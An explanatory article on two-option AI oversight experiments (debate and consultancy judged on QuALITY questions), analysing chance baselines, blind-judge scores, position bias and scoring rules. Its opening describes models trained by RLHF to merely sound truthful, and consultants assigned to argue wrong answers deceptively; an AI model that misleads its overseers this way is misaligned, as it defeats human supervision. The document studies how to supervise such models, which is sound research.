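# Judge accuracy without arguments: chance, prior belief and weak wrong answers in two-option AI oversight studies

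## What is a two-option oversight study?

A two-option oversight study is an experiment in which a judge tries to pick the correct answer to a question from two options, usually after reading arguments from people or AI systems that know more about the question than the judge does. The experimenters know which answer is correct, so they can count how often the judge picks it. Most of these studies belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

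Two-option oversight studies grew out of a worry about how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot tell true from false, this training teaches a model merely to sound truthful. They call such a model an "unreliable expert" because it has access to the truth but may not report it. As a remedy, Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already proposed in 2018 that two equally capable systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

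Such a remedy is hard to test on questions that nobody can answer, because nobody can mark the answers. Researchers therefore use a design called sandwiching, which Cotra suggested in 2021. They choose questions that an expert can answer but a non-expert cannot answer alone, give the non-expert help from an AI system, and see how close the non-expert comes to the expert. Two-option studies simplify this by replacing the expert with a fixed answer key. The judge may be a person or a weaker language model standing in for one. The experts who argue before the judge also vary. Michael and colleagues recruited competitive debaters from New York University as proxies for future AI systems, while Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models.

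### One trial

Here is an invented example of a typical item. In a science-fiction story, a pilot named Orla picks up a distress call from a small moon and flies on. The judge never sees the story but is shown the question "Why does Orla refuse to land?" and two answers: (A) she suspects the call is a recording, and (B) she fears she lacks the fuel to take off again. The correct answer is A.

Two debaters have read the story, and the experimenters have told one to defend A and the other to defend B. B's defender quotes the sentence "The gauge had been lying to her since Ceres." A's defender quotes the next sentence, in which Orla finds twice as much fuel as the gauge shows, and also quotes a line about a cough that recurs in the call at the same second every night. All three quotations are genuine, and the judge has to decide which answer they support.

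In Khan and colleagues' set-up, a simple program compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if it matches exactly and unverified if it does not. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Verification shows only that the quoted words appear in the story, so B's defender can still mislead with a real sentence. But without this check, as Khan and colleagues note, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not find out.

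The order of events differs between studies. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge first reads the question and the two answers and records a prior credence, which is a probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters take turns of at most 750 characters, and a debater may use up to 250 of those for certified quotations. The stories average 27,700 characters, so the quotations in one round reveal at most about 1.8 percent of the text. On each turn the judge revises the probabilities and either asks for another round or stops. The last probabilities are the verdict. Then everyone learns the correct answer.

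Those judges earned a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose Orla's judge asks for two more rounds and ends at 80 percent for A, the correct answer. The score is log₂(0.8) − 0.10, or about −0.42. If the judge instead ended at 80 percent for B, the score would be about −2.42. A judge who stopped immediately at 50 percent would get −1. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. The small penalty for each round discourages judges from continuing too long, because with unlimited rounds the debaters could eventually quote the entire story and the judge would no longer be a non-expert.

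Papers usually lead with accuracy, which is a coarser measure. A verdict counts as right if it favours the answer in the key, whether the judge was 51 or 99 percent sure.

Khan and colleagues instead fixed the debate length at three rounds and 900 words in total. The judge only reads the finished transcript in their basic version, but can also ask questions after each round in an interactive version. They showed each debate to their language-model judges twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because such models tend to favour the answer in a particular position.

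### Where the questions come from

The stories and questions often come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether language models could understand long documents, not to study oversight. It holds 6,737 questions about 381 texts, averaging a little over 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) each. About three quarters of the questions concern fiction from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest concern magazine articles and other non-fiction. Each question has four options. Pang and colleagues preferred multiple choice because automatic scores for free-text answers may not reflect how good an answer is.

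Twenty-two writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, were paid to read each text in full and write hard questions with one clear answer. One group of annotators then answered the questions with unlimited time, and a question stayed in the dataset only if a majority agreed on an answer and found the question unambiguous. A second group read the question and the options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had five seconds to choose. Questions that most of the second group got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which makes up half of the dataset and supplies the items for several oversight studies. The HARD label is based on how people did after a brief look at the text, and does not directly measure how they would do without seeing it.

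To make a two-option item, experimenters keep the correct answer and one of the three wrong ones, called the distractor, which is often the one annotators found most tempting. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, calls the result "Hidden Passage QuALITY" and is somewhat unsure what effect removing the other two options has. With four options, the judge would read four arguments and so see more of the passage. Radhakrishnan guessed that judges would then do worse in absolute terms but better relative to some of the baselines. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also built on QuALITY.

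Khan and colleagues recommend the dataset because a long story offers material for either side, including material that a debater can use deceptively. This matters because language models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend something plainly false, and a debate in which one side concedes tests very little.

### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two systems argue for opposing answers before the judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one system, the consultant, and can often question it.

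Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in a form best called assigned consultancy: the consultant argues for an answer the experimenters gave it, which is wrong half the time. The judge still sees both answers. In the Orla trial, the judge might hear only B's defender, who would quote the sentence about the gauge, with no opponent to quote the sentence after it. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that a round would contain as much text as a debate round, and they chose the consultant's side at random. Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once for each side, and averaged the judge's accuracy over the two runs.

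Assigned consultancy represents a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge has only one expert, cannot trust it, and the experimenters have ensured that it will be dishonest. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time. The forced errors are one reason assigned consultancy is easy to beat.

In open consultancy, the consultant argues for an answer it chose itself rather than one it was assigned. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it as a stronger baseline that is also closer to ordinary RLHF, where a model picks its own answer and training rewards it for convincing the rater. It also resembles everyday use, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the typical overseer of a deployed system as a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Roger argues that the consultant's choice can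 be trusted if the best argument for the truth convinces the judge more than the best argument for the falsehood, because a system trained to convince will then choose the truth, even if it has no preference for the truth itself. A commenter on the post doubted that this condition holds when a non-expert hears only one side, since such a judge might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational as readily as a proof that it is irrational. The objection seems fair, and only experiments with a given judge and kind of question can settle it.

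A study can obtain open consultancy from assigned consultancies it has already run. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked the question directly.

### Missing information and missing ability

Orla's judge lacks information, and could probably answer without help if it had the story. In other studies the gap is in ability, so the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at the mathematics, programming or science needed to answer the question. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap, and used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, for each. In the ability version, everyone got the question and two answers. In the information version, the debaters also got an expert's written explanation of the correct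 answer, but the judge did not. For school mathematics, the two options were short computer programs, one of which produced the right number.

More recent work focuses more on ability and expertise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, with pairings such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging the newer Opus 4.6. One system writes a solution and the judge labels it correct or incorrect, so there is no second option. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge, with both people and weaker models as judges.

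Researchers disagree about which kind of gap to study. Khan and colleagues favour hidden texts because a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. A hidden text also lets experimenters use the strongest available model as judge. Kenton and colleagues find the arrangement artificial. Future systems will presumably surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents, and a tool that certifies evidence may not exist for the questions that matter most. Elasky and colleagues add that debate over a hidden passage may help partly by giving the judge pieces of the passage, which is different from helping the judge check an argument. Radhakrishnan thought ability gaps were probably more relevant, but that information gaps were an easier place to start with the models of 2023. That seems a reasonable explanation for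 why the early studies used information gaps.

### Four figures to compare with

An accuracy of 78 percent means little until there is another number beside it. Four are in use, and they answer different questions.

| Figure | What the judge has to go on | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance score | Nothing; a coin would do as well | Whether the verdicts track the right answer at all |
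| Blind score | The question and the two answers | Whether the arguments added to what the judge could already tell |
| Full-information score | The question, the two answers and the source text | How far the judge remains from someone who has read the text |
| Score under a rival protocol | The question, the two answers and a different set of arguments | Whether one way of using the experts works better than another |

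Khan and colleagues call the blind judge of Radhakrishnan's update the "naive" judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it "QA without article". They call the full-information judge the "expert" judge and "QA with article", respectively.

Suppose judges in one experiment score 78 percent after debate, 70 after consultancy, 65 blind and 90 with the full text. The debate score is then 28 points above chance, 13 above the blind score, 8 above consultancy and 12 below the full-text score. A reader who sees only the comparison with chance will think much better of debate than one who sees only the comparison with consultancy.

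Researchers have set different targets for judge accuracy. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing, as the baseline for both debate and consultancy. Radhakrishnan wanted judges to beat a blind judge, including one allowed to reason step by step, but did not expect them to match a judge who could read the passage. Kenton and colleagues would see strong evidence for debate if judges clearly beat the blind score and, where there is a text to hide, were as accurate as a judge who has read it. Khan and colleagues chose consultancy as the baseline where the judge lacks information, and the judge's unaided performance where it lacks ability.

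Not every study can supply all four scores. When the judge lacks ability rather than information, the blind judge already has all the information, so there is no separate full-information score. When the judge lacks a hidden text, the full-information score may come from another study. Khan and colleagues ran no full-information condition with people. Instead, they used the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' annotators, who had the text but chose among four options. Khan and colleagues treated this figure as a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly.

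## Why is 50 percent the chance score, and what does it leave out?

The chance score is 50 percent because a judge who guesses at random between two answers, one of them correct, picks the correct one half the time. Suppose the judge tosses a coin, choosing A on heads and B on tails. Whichever answer is correct, the judge has a one-half probability of choosing it, so the expected accuracy over a list of questions is also one half, regardless of their subject or difficulty.

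A judge can also end up at 50 percent without tossing a coin. Let *g* be the share of questions on which the judge picks the first option, and *c* the share on which the first option is correct. If the judge's picks have nothing to do with which answer is correct, the expected accuracy is

*gc* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *c*).

This comes to 50 percent whenever *g* or *c* is one half. So if experimenters put the correct answer first on half of the questions, every judge who ignores the content can expect 50 percent, including one who picks the first option every time. If they put it first on 70 percent of the questions, that same judge scores 70 percent without reading a word. (A similar problem arises when a judge accepts or rejects single answers and most of them are correct.)

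The chance score depends only on the format of the test, not on what a particular judge can already tell from the question and the two answers.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Language models often have it, to very different degrees. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which three models compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts across the two orders for 25 percent of the pairs, a small Qwen model for 44 percent and a small Llama model for 76 percent.

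Even the direction of the bias is hard to predict. For 21 of the 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose whichever answer came first. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a different dataset, the same model leaned towards the second position, choosing it in both orders in 273 of the 329 comparisons that showed a bias. Experimenters therefore have to balance the order of the answers, because they can't subtract a known amount of bias.

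Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Base always predicted option A. Such a judge would score 100 percent if the correct answer always came first and 0 percent if it always came second. Kenton and colleagues learned from private communication that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they showed a debate in only one order. But the main experiments by Khan and colleagues used both orders, so a judge that always picks A is right in exactly one of the two showings and scores 50 percent.

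Judging each question twice, with the answers swapped the second time, doubles the number of judgements. Randomising the order requires only one judgement per question and puts the correct answer first half the time on average, though not necessarily in any one sample. Kenton and colleagues compared the two methods and found no significant difference in mean accuracy, and only slightly less variance with swapping. They concluded that randomising is enough.

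Neither method removes the bias from the judge's decisions. If a judge has a faint hint that B is correct but picks A out of habit, the hint is lost, and balancing the order pulls the score towards 50 percent. A blind judge may be especially prone to this because it has little other information. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Khan and colleagues found that human judges showed very little position bias overall, but notably more when they saw no arguments. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that model judges often had more position bias in debate than under other protocols, perhaps because a debate puts the arguments in an order as well as the answers.

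### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of a judge's correct verdicts are lucky even when the positions are balanced. A simple correction estimates how many. Let *k* be the share of questions to which the judge truly knows the answer, and suppose the judge guesses on all the others. The judge gets all of the known questions right and half of the rest, so the accuracy *a* is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives *k* = 2*a* − 1.

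Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates between people. The correction gives *k* = 0.68, meaning that the judges knew 68 percent of the answers, guessed the other 32 percent and got half of those right. An accuracy of 67 percent gives *k* = 0.34, so a fall of 17 points in accuracy halves the share of questions that the judge knows.

Michael and colleagues used the same half-credit reasoning to estimate the best score their questions allowed. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the answer in the key was really correct. They called it totally ambiguous 10 percent of the time and leaned towards incorrect about 3 percent. Counting each ambiguous question as half right gave a ceiling of about 92.5 percent, or a *k* of 0.85, so the *k* of 0.68 is closer to the highest achievable score than it would be if the ceiling were 1.

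The correction assumes that when the judge doesn't know an answer, it guesses with a 50 percent chance of being right, which is often false. A judge might know nothing for certain but have a hunch on every question that is right 84 percent of the time. The formula would still give 68 percent as the share of answers the judge knows. The formula can also give too low a figure. If a judge knows 80 percent of the answers and picks the wrong option on all the others, its accuracy is 80 percent and the formula gives 60 percent.

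The correction removes the effect of lucky guesses but still counts answers the judge could have worked out before the debate began, so *k* doesn't measure what the debate itself achieved. If the wording alone gives away the answer to a third of the questions, those questions are included in *k* even though the debaters didn't help the judge answer them.

### How far luck can move a score

A judge who guesses will rarely score exactly 50 percent on a finite set of questions. With *n* independent questions and a true accuracy of *p*, the usual 95 percent margin is about

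1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For scores near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 47 questions, the number in Khan and colleagues' main test with people, and about 9 points with 128, the number Kenton and colleagues sampled for each task. Someone guessing at random could easily score 60 percent on the smaller set, and occasionally more. The margin for the difference between two scores is about 1.4 times as large if they come from separate sets of the same size. Researchers can reduce it by testing both protocols on the same questions, because a hard question then tends to lower both scores.

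Collecting more judgments on the same questions reduces the margin of error less than collecting independent judgments would. Khan and colleagues' blind human judges made 480 judgments on 24 questions, or 20 per question. The margin would be about 4.5 points if all the judgments were independent, but 20 points if the judges all gave the same answer to each question, because there would then be only 24 independent observations.

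The right figure is somewhere in between, and a standard formula from survey statistics can estimate it. With *m* judgments per question and a correlation of *ρ* between judgments on the same question, *n* judgments are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For illustration, a correlation of 0.2 would make the 480 judgments equivalent to 100 independent ones, with a margin of about 10 points. Blind judges probably agree with each other quite often, because they see the same few words and the same tempting distractor.

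These margins apply to claims about questions of this kind in general. The few readers who care only about those 24 questions can ignore the uncertainty that comes from choosing them.

Kenton and colleagues averaged the two swapped versions of each question before calculating their confidence intervals, so that no question counted twice. Michael and colleagues treated their debates as independent, but acknowledged that this was not strictly true because they drew several questions from each story and sometimes ran several debates on one question. They checked whether verdicts varied less within a question than across the whole dataset, and found no clear sign that the choice of question decided the outcome. The check was not very sensitive, because they had only about one and a half human debates per question. They also fitted a model that allowed for differences between judges, and the advantage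 of human debate over human consultancy was still statistically significant, but only just (*p* = 0.0487).

### How a judge can score below 50 percent

A judge with prior beliefs can consistently score below 50 percent if the wrong answers look better than the right ones, whereas a judge who guesses at random does so only through bad luck.

Before either debater has written anything, a sensible reader in the position of Orla's judge might well choose B and be wrong, because running out of fuel is an ordinary reason not to land on a moon, while suspecting that a distress call is a recording is a strange one. On a set full of such questions, this reader would score below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

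The guessing formula can be extended to cover this. Let *w* be the share of questions on which the distractor misleads the judge, and suppose the judge guesses only where it neither knows the answer nor is misled. The accuracy becomes

*a* = ½ + (*k* − *w*)/2.

If a judge knows 30 percent of the answers, is misled on 50 percent of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 40 percent. The simple correction would then give a *k* of −0.2. A share can't be negative, so this result is a sign that the answers the judge didn't know were not all fair guesses.

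The formula also shows that a judge with opinions can score exactly 50 percent. A judge who guesses every time gets this score, but so does one who knows 40 percent of the answers, is misled on another 40 percent and guesses the rest. Debaters would need to give the first judge information, but they would also need to persuade the second to give up some firm beliefs.

The way researchers choose questions can push scores below 50 percent. HARD questions with tempting distractors may do this, but not necessarily, because the hurried readers who got them wrong chose among four options and had glimpsed the text. The questions in TruthfulQA, one of Kenton and colleagues' datasets, go further and tend to draw out falsehoods that language models have learned by imitating people. A judge who believes the same falsehood will choose the wrong answer, perhaps with great confidence.

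A score slightly below 50 percent is weak evidence that any of this has happened. Khan and colleagues' blind model judges scored 48 percent on the 47-question set, which is well within the range expected from guessing. A score of 20 percent on the same set would show that the judge's opinions were closely related to the correct answers, but in the wrong direction. Reversing every verdict would then give 80 percent, but nobody could know to do that without the answer key.

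### When the judge reports a probability

Michael and colleagues score judges by log₂(*p*) minus 0.05 for each extra turn, so scores closer to zero are better. A judge who always reports 50/50 and stops at once scores log₂(0.5) = −1, which is the chance score under this rule.

Only one of Michael and colleagues' four conditions beat −1:

| Who argued, and how | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
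|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| AI, consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |
| AI, debate | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| People, consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |

In all four conditions, the judges were significantly more accurate than chance. Yet in three of them, as Michael and colleagues remark, the average judge would have scored better by flipping a coin at the start. This must mean reporting 50/50, because a judge who tossed a coin and then reported 95 percent for the side it picked would average about −2.2.

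Michael and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the penalty for extra turns, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. If an average of four rounds means three decisions to continue, the penalty in human consultancy was about 0.15. Without the penalty, the score would still have been about −1.09 in human consultancy and, by the same calculation, about −1.00 in AI consultancy and −1.06 in AI debate. Judges who were right in about three quarters of cases would therefore have scored no better than someone who reported 50/50 throughout.

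This is possible because the logarithm punishes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a judge is right 78 percent of the time and reports 95 percent confidence in every verdict. Each correct verdict earns log₂(0.95), or about −0.07, and each mistake earns log₂(0.05), or about −4.32. The average is

0.78 × (−0.07) + 0.22 × (−4.32) ≈ −1.01,

which is slightly worse than reporting 50/50. If the same judge reported 78 percent confidence each time, the average would be about −0.76. At 99 percent confidence it would be about −1.47, although the verdicts and the accuracy would be the same in all three cases.

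A judge who is right with probability *q* gets the best average score by reporting *q*. Before the turn penalty, that score is never below −1, and it equals −1 only when *q* is one half. An average clearly below −1 after removing the penalty is therefore a sign that the judge's reported probabilities were wrong, usually because they were too extreme. Michael and colleagues found that judges who reported 90 percent or more were overconfident in all four conditions. Even in human debate, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time.

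## How often is a judge right without reading any argument?

Blind judges, who read no arguments, picked the correct answer between 48 and 67 percent of the time on two-option QuALITY questions in tests from 2023 and early 2024. A score of 48 percent is about what guessing gives. A judge who scores 67 percent picks the correct answer about twice as often as the distractor.

A short prompt is enough to measure a judge's accuracy without arguments. Kenton and colleagues, for example, told each model judge that it was an expert looking for the correct answer to a question, listed the two answers in random order and asked which was more likely to be correct. They didn't tell the judge that some questions were about an article it couldn't see.

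The scores below come from separate blind runs, so they rest on different judgments from the debate scores, and for the human judges the questions were different too. (Other studies ask the same judge for an opinion before and after the arguments.)

| Study | Judge | Questions | Prompt | Blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | Fine-tuned Claude 2 | 500 held-out QuALITY questions, fiction and non-fiction | Wording not published | 67.2% |
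| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | The same, after 25 training steps | The same 500 | Wording not published | 66.0% |
| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | The same, after 50 training steps | The same 500 | Wording not published | 67.0% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Language model, probably GPT-4-Turbo | 47 QuALITY science-fiction questions | Question and two answers | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | 24 other QuALITY science-fiction questions, 480 judgments | Question and two answers, no transcript | 60% |

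Every model in the table dates from 2023, so these figures are history.

### Training a blind judge

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan trained a judge to predict the correct answer to QuALITY questions from the question, the two options and the debaters' arguments. Any improvement could have come from learning to weigh arguments or from learning something about the questions that helps without them. As a control, Radhakrishnan trained a second, blind judge on the same 1,586 questions and correct answers but without the arguments, and tested both judges on 500 questions that neither had trained on.

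Training did not improve the blind judge's accuracy on new questions. The judge got 336 of the 500 right before training, 330 after 25 steps and 335 after 50. Radhakrishnan's explanation is that it had only memorised the answers to the training questions.

Radhakrishnan's blind judge failed to improve even though the held-out questions were probably not entirely new to it, which makes the result more telling. QuALITY has about 18 questions per text, and Radhakrishnan picked the 500 at random, apparently question by question. Many of them would then share a story with a training question, and the correct answer to one question about a story can hint at the answer to another. Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both avoided this problem by never giving a person two questions about the same story.

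The questions may still share a giveaway. Claude 2 might have picked up on it without extra training, or 50 steps might have been too few to learn it. But the judge evidently did much better than guessing from the start. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a score of 67 percent is far above what luck would produce.

### Models at 48 percent, people at 60

Khan and colleagues ran the blind condition on models partly to check for contamination, meaning that the test material was in a judge's training data. A score of 48 percent gives no sign of contamination. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's training data probably did include the stories, since they are in the public domain. If so, a model can be trained on a story and still be unable to answer hard questions about it.

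Each of the 47 questions appeared in both orders, so 48 percent is about 45 correct verdicts out of 94. The judge may have been guessing, or it may have had prior beliefs that were right about as often as they were wrong.

The people who scored 60 percent had some experience. Khan and colleagues had recruited 30 workers, dropped nine for low agreement with the others or poor written explanations, and used the rest in experiments from November 2023 until the blind test in January. But the workers only learned the correct answers to the easier questions in their training phase, so they had little chance to find out what tempting wrong answers in the HARD set tend to look like.

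With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, people's true blind score on questions of this kind could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. Their 12-point lead over the model is poor evidence that they guess better, because people and the model answered different questions and the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points.

### Blind scores on other kinds of question

Kenton and colleagues ran the blind condition on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Four models judged the eight text tasks, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can process images, judged the ninth. Kenton and colleagues chart the scores for each task and discuss them mainly by type of task.

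A blind score means different things across the nine tasks. On the six with no hidden text, it measures how good the judge is at mathematics, logic, science or whatever else the task requires, so a score well above 50 percent should not be surprising. The two versions of GPQA give a blind judge the same kind of test, because it never sees the expert's explanation that debaters get in one version.

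The other three tasks do have a hidden text. One of them, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Kenton and colleagues warn that the article may be unnecessary, because language models probably know far more about BoolQ's facts than about QuALITY's stories. One of their example questions is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, and a judge who knows some anatomy can say no without seeing the article. A high blind score on BoolQ would therefore suggest that the judge knows the facts, not that it could guess what happens in an unfamiliar story.

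Kenton and colleagues' main results average BoolQ, QuALITY and the hidden-text version of GPQA into one group, which they call "extractive" tasks. The blind score for this group therefore combines questions that judges can't answer reliably without the text with questions that they perhaps can.

The wrong answers also differ between tasks. For most of the multiple-choice datasets, Kenton and colleagues kept one wrong answer at random. For QuALITY, they used questions from a set of 400 that Khan and colleagues had prepared, each with its most tempting wrong answer. A random wrong answer is often easier to reject, so a judge could have a higher blind score on one task than on another just because the wrong answers are weaker.

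### Judges who say they have no idea

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges stated how likely they thought each answer was before reading any argument, though none of the four conditions had them make their final decision without arguments. These initial probabilities were between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates, and between 35 and 65 percent in 97 percent. Michael and colleagues cite these figures to support their claim that judges can almost never guess the answer from prior knowledge.

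The figures show that the judges felt unsure, but they could still have been right more than half the time. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 52 percent on seven questions out of ten, and 48 percent on the other three. All ten credences are within the narrow band, but if forced to choose, this judge would have a blind score of 70 percent.

The credences would limit the blind score if the judges were well calibrated, meaning that when they gave an answer a 55 percent chance, it was correct 55 percent of the time. The most favourable case is then one in which the judges were 55 percent sure of their preferred answer in 91 percent of debates, 65 percent sure in another 6 percent and completely certain in the remaining 3 percent. Their expected accuracy would be

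0.91 × 0.55 + 0.06 × 0.65 + 0.03 × 1.00 ≈ 0.57.

Calibrated judges with these credences would be right between 50 and 57 percent of the time without reading any argument. That is close to chance, and supports a weaker version of Michael and colleagues' claim.

But the prior credences may not have been calibrated. The scoring rule used only the final probability and the number of extra rounds, so a careless first number carried no penalty. A judge who is about to read arguments from both sides may well enter 50/50 without thinking hard about which answer is likelier. By contrast, the website that Khan and colleagues built for their human judges accepted probabilities in steps of 5 percent but excluded 50, so a judge had to favour one answer. This can reveal a leaning that the judge would otherwise not bother to report.

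Both studies used tempting distractors and science-fiction stories from QuALITY's HARD subset, and their results don't clearly conflict. A blind score of 60 percent with a margin of 10 points is compatible with a true score of 57 or 50 percent. Comparing Michael and colleagues' prior credences with the answer key would be a more direct test, with an exact 50/50 counted as half right and any other credence as a vote for the answer it favours.

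### Why do two QuALITY studies differ by 19 points?

The model judge in Radhakrishnan's study scored 67 percent, while the one in Khan and colleagues' study scored 48 percent, although both sets of questions came from QuALITY. Chance may account for part of this 19-point gap. The margin of error on the gap is about 15 points, mostly because one set has only 47 questions, so the true gap could be as small as 4 points or as large as 34. The difference is probably real, but it may not be large.

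Both studies offered the correct answer beside a tempting distractor. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the hurried annotators had answered correctly, and Radhakrishnan told the judge in the debate instructions that the questions met the same condition.

The most obvious difference is subject matter. Khan and colleagues used only science fiction, so that real-world knowledge wouldn't help. Radhakrishnan's questions also covered magazine articles. One question asks for the most "foolproof" way for the President to carry on an affair. The options are getting his wife's permission and a detailed scheme involving an aide's adjoining hotel room. The scheme is correct, and someone who hasn't seen the article could reasonably guess that.

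Non-fiction is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. It accounts for about a quarter of the questions in QuALITY. If a judge scored 48 percent on the fiction and got every non-fiction question right, its overall score would be

0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 100 = 61 percent.

For the judge to reach 67 percent overall, non-fiction would have to make up at least 37 percent of the questions, and the judge would have to get all of those right. This assumes that the judge's true score on fiction is 48 percent. If it were 56 percent or more, which the margin of error allows, the non-fiction questions could just about raise the overall score to 67 percent.

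Some of the other differences ought to have made Khan and colleagues' blind score higher, not lower:

- They required every annotator with unlimited time to have chosen the correct answer and found the question unambiguous. Radhakrishnan's instructions mention only one such check, by a single validator. A stricter check removes questions with a doubtful answer key, on which a sensible guess is often marked wrong.
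- They used the distractor that annotators had rated as the best one. Radhakrishnan's choice also took into account which wrong answers the hurried annotators had actually picked, which should make the distractors at least as tempting.
- Their judge was probably the stronger model. They found GPT-4-Turbo better at judging debates than Claude 2.1, the successor to the model that Radhakrishnan used.

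Khan and colleagues also removed questions that annotators thought could be answered from very little context, which could have had the opposite effect. A question that depends on a large part of the story may be harder to guess than one about a single event. This seems plausible, but neither study tested it.

The judges may also have differed in more than general ability. Radhakrishnan started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 but doesn't describe the fine-tuning. If it included multiple-choice reading questions, the model could have been unusually good at guessing which option a question writer intended as correct. Position bias could have lowered the other judge's accuracy by hiding any weak leaning it had towards the correct answer.

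A blind judge could also use information about the dataset in the prompt. In the published instructions for the judge who read arguments, Radhakrishnan explains that English teachers wrote the questions, that most questions require a full understanding of the passage, and that the wrong option is the most plausible distractor. A blind judge told that people in a hurry usually get these questions wrong might become suspicious of whichever answer looks obvious. In the Orla example, that would be a reason to prefer the recording over the lack of fuel.

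Radhakrishnan's blind judge may not have received the same introduction. Khan and colleagues' blind judge probably received nothing like it, since they describe giving the model only the question and the possible answers. Kenton and colleagues, who adapted many of their prompts from that study, also gave no information about how the questions were chosen. They compared blind judges that answered immediately with ones that first wrote out their reasoning, and found no consistent benefit from the reasoning under any protocol. So whether the judge reasoned step by step is probably not the main explanation, at least for models like theirs.

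No one has tested whether subject matter, context, fine-tuning or the prompt explains the gap. An experiment could separate most of these explanations by running both judges on both sets of questions, with and without the dataset's description in the prompt, and reporting fiction and non-fiction separately. If the same judge scored differently on the two sets, the filters or the subject matter would be responsible. If the two judges scored differently on the same questions, the likely causes would be the model's training or its position bias. Each set would need several hundred questions, because with 47 even a 10-point difference could easily be luck.

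### Can later studies reuse these scores?

Researchers using a newer judge can't safely assume that its blind score is either 48 or 67 percent. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judge models tended to do better in the baseline conditions as well as in debate on their larger set of 400 questions. Their strongest judge was a model from 2023. A more capable model might infer more from the wording of a question, or remember more of a story from its training data. The filters don't prevent this, because they depend on which questions people found hard in 2021.

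A high blind score may not carry over to a new set of questions. The scores in the table vary even though they come from a single dataset, with fairly similar filters and models released within months of each other. A study can avoid this problem by measuring the blind score on its own questions, with its own judge and prompt. This takes one short query per question, or two if each question is repeated with the answers swapped, and about 400 questions are enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

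## What gives the right answer away?

A blind judge can beat chance by knowing the subject, remembering the text or dataset from training, picking up clues in the wording of the options, or guessing what the question writer had in mind. A blind score of 65 percent doesn't by itself show which of these, or what mixture of them, produced it.

The source of a judge's blind score matters because only some of that success would exist outside a test. A person supervising a real AI system also knows things about the subject, so subject knowledge is a fair part of the judge's starting point. But a real user's question has no published answer key, and no wrong answer written to go beside the right one. A judge whose blind score depends on memory of the answers, wording or the writer's habits would therefore do worse at real oversight than on the test.

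### Knowledge of the subject

Studies that hide a text from the judge try to limit the judge's prior knowledge by using fiction. Most of the stories that Khan and colleagues used date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so their human judges had probably not read them. But judges can still use what they know about the real world and about fiction. In the Orla example, real pilots worry about fuel, which favours answer B, while distress calls in science fiction are often traps, which favours A.

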